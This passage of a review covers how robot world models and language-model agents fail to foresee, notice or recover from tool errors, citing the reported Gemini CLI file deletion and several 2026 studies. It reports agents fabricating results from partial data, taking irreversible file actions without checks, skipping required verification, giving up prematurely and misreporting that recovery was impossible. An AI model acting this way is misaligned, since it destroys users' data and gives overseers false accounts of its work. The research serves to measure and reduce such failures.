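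The researchers tested the method on a choice between two slot machines. The better machine pays 1 with probability 1 − p, but the recorded player chose it with probability p. With p = 0.1, the better machine pays 90% of the time and accounts for 10% of the plays, while the worse one pays 10% of the time and accounts for 90%. Wins on each machine therefore make up 9% of all plays, so an agent conditioned on winning picks between the machines at random and wins half the time. The method came close to the best possible result for every p from 0.1 to 0.5.

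In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice, the two methods performed similarly on fairly good recordings. On poor ones, where the recorded agent had acted at random 70% of the time, Decision Transformer did little better than copying the recordings, while the new method still performed reasonably well. The new method also generally did better on simulated robots with noise added to their movements. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent gets the return it expects, but the proof assumes that the networks learn their targets perfectly. The method can't join the good parts of two mediocre episodes into a better one.

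### Robot world models that expect success

Robotics researchers now use learned video models to predict whether a robot's movements will work. A modern video generator can produce a different future each time it runs, so it does not have to average the possible futures into one. It may still show success too often if its training videos mostly show robots succeeding.

In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction given to the video model Wan2.2 specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean video of the robot lifting it. The paper attributes this to training data that consists mostly of successes, and reports that models also tend to show success when the robot's actions are changed so that it should fail. Such a video looks entirely plausible, unlike the ball going through the post.

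*DreamTrue* (2026) measured how this affects estimates of success. The researchers took 240 action sequences from four robot policies on three two-handed tasks, each with an easy and a hard setting. The models generated videos of the results, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded. A simulator supplied the true results. The baseline model's estimates followed the line 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate, so a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Many of the extra successes were grasps that failed in the simulator but worked in the video.

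After further training on alternative actions and their consequences, the average error fell from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points, and the overall bias almost disappeared. If the sequences were spread evenly over the 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, each success rate is based on only ten attempts. The results therefore provide little information about failures that occur one time in 100.

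Making a model more pessimistic is not enough to make it distinguish successful actions from failing ones well. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes CureWM, a repair that trains the model on altered versions of recorded actions together with their real results. The paper also tests labeling every altered action as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This reduced optimism in training but also lowered the predicted value of good actions. On new cases, the gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.103 with this labeling and 0.282 with CureWM.

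Better predictions of failure did not clearly lead to better control. When the repaired model was used to choose among candidate actions, the researchers found no statistically established benefit, and in one set of simulated tasks the repair conflicted with control performance. The model also predicts only a short way ahead, so it can miss failures whose consequences appear later. The hardware tests covered two objects and one robot.

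*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) offers a reason why more accurate predictions can lead to worse control: a planner has to pick the better candidate action, while training usually rewards closeness to the recorded result. Suppose two grasps have true costs of 10 and 12. A model that predicts 15 and 17 is wrong by 5 each time, but the planner still chooses the better grasp. If the model instead predicts 11.5 and 11, its errors are at most 1.5, but the planner chooses the worse grasp.

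Other recent designs give the planner several futures. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) learns a probability distribution over compressed future scenes, for use when something important is hidden from view. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) keeps a weighted set of possible futures so that a planner can consider the worst of them as well as the average. Suppose one route always takes 10 minutes, and another takes 5 but has a 1% chance of an accident that brings the total to 305. The second has the lower average, 8 minutes, but a planner that limits the chance of an accident to 0.5% would reject it.

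The planner can apply that limit only if the model assigns the accident roughly the right probability. A small set of recorded trips may contain no accidents, just as Robust FF's simulations could miss a rare outcome.

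## Language-model agents that plan on expected results

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI to reorganize a folder and reportedly lost nearly everything in it. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line language-model agent. In such an agent, a large language model (a neural network trained on text) chooses actions, known as tool calls, such as running commands or editing files. The output of each tool call is added to the text from which the model chooses its next action.

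The agent appears to have assumed that a command had its nominal (intended) outcome and to have built the next steps on that assumption.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), the user wanted to rename a directory and move its contents into a new subdirectory. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename the directory it was working in, and proposed creating a new directory and moving the files there. The table compares the nominal outcomes with the user's later reconstruction of what happened.

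| Command | Nominal outcome | Reported outcome | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the directory | The directory exists | No directory appears | Nothing to reverse |
| Move the first file | The file is in the directory | Windows gives the file the name meant for the directory | Yes, by renaming it |
| Move the second file | Both files are in the directory | The second file takes the same name and overwrites the first | Not without a backup |
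| Move each later file | All the files are in the directory | Each file overwrites the one before | Not without a backup |

The agent never listed the directories to confirm that the new one existed (a read-after-write check). If the reconstruction is right, a check after the first move could still have prevented any loss, because that move only renamed a file. With ten files, each of the next nine moves would have destroyed one. When the user asked the agent to undo the moves, it looked for the files in a directory that had never existed.

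Most of this account comes from one person. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to July 21 and links to the user's GitHub report and a purported log of the session. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, an extract from a Mashable report, also attributes the claim of loss to a GitHub user. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* also covers the case and describes the GitHub post as deleted.

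The site frontpage has a copy of a Hacker News discussion that quotes the user's account. He warns that he has "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows command line works and that he wrote the analysis with the help of AI. The discussion also quotes Gemini's final message, which states that the directory creation "likely failed silently" and that the agent misread the moves as successful. The message gives the files' location as unknown and does not mention overwriting. There is therefore better evidence that the agent wrongly assumed success than that the files were overwritten, although the model's explanation of its own error may also be a guess.

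### Planning first, acting step by step and simulating

In a plan-first design, the model writes all the steps before the agent carries out any. Such a plan usually covers only the nominal outcome of each step, like a plan from a single-outcome determinization. The later steps stay the same whatever the tools return, unless the designer asks for branches or has the model revise the plan after an error.

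ReAct, a design that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, alternates between reasoning and single actions. The model receives the output of each tool call before it chooses the next one, so it can respond to any outcome that the output reveals. But ReAct doesn't require the model to reason about what could go wrong before it acts, so the model may take a step that turns out to be irreversible.

WebDreamer, a 2024 design for agents that use websites, adds a simulation before each action. A language model proposes several actions, describes how each would change the page, and scores the predicted results. The agent takes the action with the best score, reads the real page and repeats the process. This can help with actions that a website may not let the agent undo, such as placing an order.

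However, if the model describes only one result per action, it can leave out the failure, as a single-prediction world model can. Asking for several descriptions helps only if some of them include the failure. If one description in 20 mentioned that creating a directory might fail, ten independent descriptions would all omit the failure about 60% of the time.

Small risks add up over a long task. If each tool call goes as expected 98% of the time, independently of the others, then all 20 calls in a task go as expected in 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). To raise this to 90%, each call would have to go as expected about 99.5% of the time. Using feedback to correct errors can be easier. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten deviations, the share of runs without an unrepaired deviation rises from 67% to 96%. Real errors are often related, though. For example, an agent that is mistaken about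 where a folder is will make an error in every later call that uses it.

### Failures to foresee, notice and recover

Determinization is only an analogy for what these agents do. A determinizing planner starts with a model that lists the outcomes of each action and removes some of them by a known rule, but a language model has no such list. It may be able to describe a failure when asked and still not account for it when choosing an action. For instance, AI helped the Gemini user explain how the Windows move command can overwrite files.

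FF-Replan receives the true state after every action, whereas a language-model agent receives only the tool's output, which may be incomplete or wrong. The agent has to decide whether to look further, and it may misread what it finds. Noticing the deviation is therefore the first of the three conditions for successful replanning that can fail.

In the file loss, as the user reconstructed it, the agent failed in three ways:

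- It failed to foresee that a move could overwrite a file.
- It failed to notice that the directory did not exist.
- It failed to recover the files afterwards.

Noticing the missing directory in time would have prevented the loss even if the agent had foreseen nothing.

### Error messages and wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured separately whether models noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated services such as travel booking, trading and a file system. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong. Three of the four fault types (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the usual format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and excluded 226 in which the fault never occurred.

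Another language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human reader's 86% of the time. A run counted as a recovery if the simulated service ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
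| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed all three kinds of error message about equally often but reported a problem in only 58.8% of the trials with a wrong value. To notice a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, for example a fuel level with the size of the tank. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had succeeded, so some of their reports in the wrong-value trials may not have been reactions to the wrong value.

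The first row also shows that two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This rate ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three of the other models. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery below the overall rate. A tester who expected every faulty run to match a single clean run would have blamed every fault for differences that also occur without faults.

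The results overstate how well agents recovered from a wrong value, because this fault changed what the agent read but left the service intact. An agent could make the right booking but tell the user the wrong price, and the trial would still count as a recovery.

Noticing a fault did not clearly lead to recovery either. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. These rates combine missing tools, which are easy to notice but hard to work around, with wrong values, which are hard to notice but leave the service intact. When Kraishan controlled for the type of fault, noticing was associated with 1.51 times the odds of recovery. Controlling for the model as well reduced this to 1.29, which was no longer statistically significant.

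### Incomplete data that looks complete

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) examines what agents tell users after a tool fails. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Every task had another way to get the answer. The researchers planned 2,100 runs with nine types of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one.

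The table shows five of the nine faults. "Fabricated" means the agent stated a wrong or unsupported result as fact. "Honest failure" includes runs in which the agent gave no result.

| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
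| Locked database | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Partial data misled the agents most often, at a rate of 38.3%. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent summed them and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. The rate probably understates the danger, because the fault did not change the output in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

To test whether the content of a tool's result caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool call the same and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. The difference was small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated answers in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a refusal.

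The agents rarely questioned a faulty result that looked usable. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, they repeated the affected call at most once. An agent has no reason to replan when the data seem to fit its plan. The robot whose Kalman filter became confident in a wrong position had the same problem.

Models that were good at finishing tasks still sometimes fabricated answers when they failed. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar rates of correct answers (67.6% and 62.9%), but DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0%. With partial data, even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 27.2% of runs.

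The two studies give conflicting evidence on whether extra reasoning helps. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without writing out their reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the rate of correct answers hardly changed. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, but recovered no more often. The measure of noticing may explain part of the conflict, because a reasoning model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it in its message would count as having missed it.

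### Retrying, changing the call or stopping

An agent that has noticed an error still has to choose the right response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes temporary errors, after which the agent should repeat the call, from errors that require a different call and errors the agent can't fix. After a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

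The researchers improved this by changing how they presented the error to the model. Their software kept the failed call in the conversation and added a note, as a new user message, describing the failure and the appropriate response. On explicit errors in a benchmark called ToolMaze, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps because most of the faults there had hardly lowered recovery.

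Retrying is not always safe. Suppose an agent orders a part and the connection times out after the shop has recorded the order. If the agent assumes the order failed and sends it again, the shop delivers two parts. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a call only when repetition is safe. Here the agent would mistake a success for a failure, the reverse of the error in the file loss. Checking the list of orders before retrying would prevent the mistake.

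Advice can also make an agent give up too early. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) had agents create an issue and a report in GitLab, a platform for software projects, while some tool calls failed. When an agent tried to finish with steps missing, it got either a neutral message offering another turn or a list of the unfinished steps with advice. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, succeeded in 65.7% of runs with the neutral message and 57.4% with the advice.

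In 20 pairs of otherwise matching runs, the agent succeeded with the neutral message and failed with the advice. All 20 involved limits, lasting one or five seconds, on how often the agent could call GitLab. The advised agents noticed the problem but made no further tool calls and reported the task as incomplete. Waiting a few seconds would probably have solved the problem. The advice included an instruction to report any step that remained blocked, which may have caused the agents to stop, but Gupta could not isolate the cause.

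An agent can also be wrong about whether recovery is possible. ITPro describes another data loss in July 2025, in which a coding agent from Replit told a user that it could not restore his database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

### Evidence that newer models recover

In Gupta's later experiments, two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model, completed every recoverable task for which Gupta had a result, even without advice. On the same tasks, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 72 of 96 runs with neutral messages and 82 of 96 with advice and extra information about what had happened.

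Recovery was relatively easy in these tasks because the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, and the surrounding software handled some retries automatically. Sol also had difficulty in an earlier experiment, where advice reduced its success rate by 7.9 percentage points. All of the losses occurred during bursts of server errors. Gupta graded the runs with software, without human validation.

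Some older models also respond sensibly to visible errors. In Kraishan's trials, agents made an identical call three or more times in a row after less than 2% of faults. DeepSeek-V4 could also repair its environment. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions of a locked file, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Outside a test, someone may have locked the file on purpose, so the agent would need to know whether it was allowed to unlock it.

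Training can also teach recovery. Kraishan cites PALADIN, which raised agents' recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86% by training them on examples of tool errors. The agents' difficulties with visible errors therefore do not look like a fixed limit of language models. The evidence on silent errors is weaker, because neither Kraishan nor Kaynar and colleagues tested the largest current models as agents. Kaynar and colleagues used one, Claude Opus 5.5, only to grade the answers.

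### Checks and reversible steps

Telling an agent to check its work is the simplest precaution, but it has had limited success. Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it noticed no more faults than before. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but with partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. The instruction doesn't help when an agent assumes that partial data is complete, because the agent then sees nothing to report.

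Agents also skip checks that the task requires, which does no harm until something goes wrong. In Gupta's fault-free runs, GPT-4.1 with neutral messages produced the correct issue and report in all 32 runs with known results, but in 15 of them it left out required steps such as reading the source files and verifying the result.

In other runs, the tool reported a successful verification that had never taken place. GPT-4o mini completed all the required steps in one of 24 such runs when nothing alerted it to the problem, and in 23 of 24 when the software offered it another turn. The offer contained no details, but its timing indicated that the agent's answer had not yet been accepted.

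Ordinary code can do some checks more reliably than a language model. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether the numbers in an agent's answer appear in the tool outputs and recalculates sums, averages and counts. If something doesn't match, the monitor lets the agent correct its answer. A second language model checks for other problems, such as answering a different question. The monitor raised the rate of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. An earlier version that only asked a language model whether an answer was fabricated rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

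With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts checking the agent's steps only after an error appears, and a truncated table produces no error. A total calculated from half the rows also agrees with the rows the agent received, so the monitor would need separate information, such as the number of rows in the original table, to catch the mistake.

For risky actions, the check has to come before the action. A file tool could have preconditions, like an action in PPDDL, and move a file only if the destination directory exists and contains no file of the same name. This would have stopped the Gemini agent at the first move, even if the agent had not foreseen the overwriting or noticed the missing directory. The agent could also have left the irreversible step until last by copying the files, checking the copies and then deleting the originals.

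Backups make more mistakes reversible. One participant in the Hacker News discussion posted part of a session in which Claude deleted a whole source file while removing one unused function. It detected the mistake immediately and restored the file with a version-control command. According to the participant, this was the wrong command and worked only because the agent had instructions to save a version after every step. Another participant pointed out that an agent can delete the folder that holds the saved versions, so the backup is safe only if the agent can't change it.
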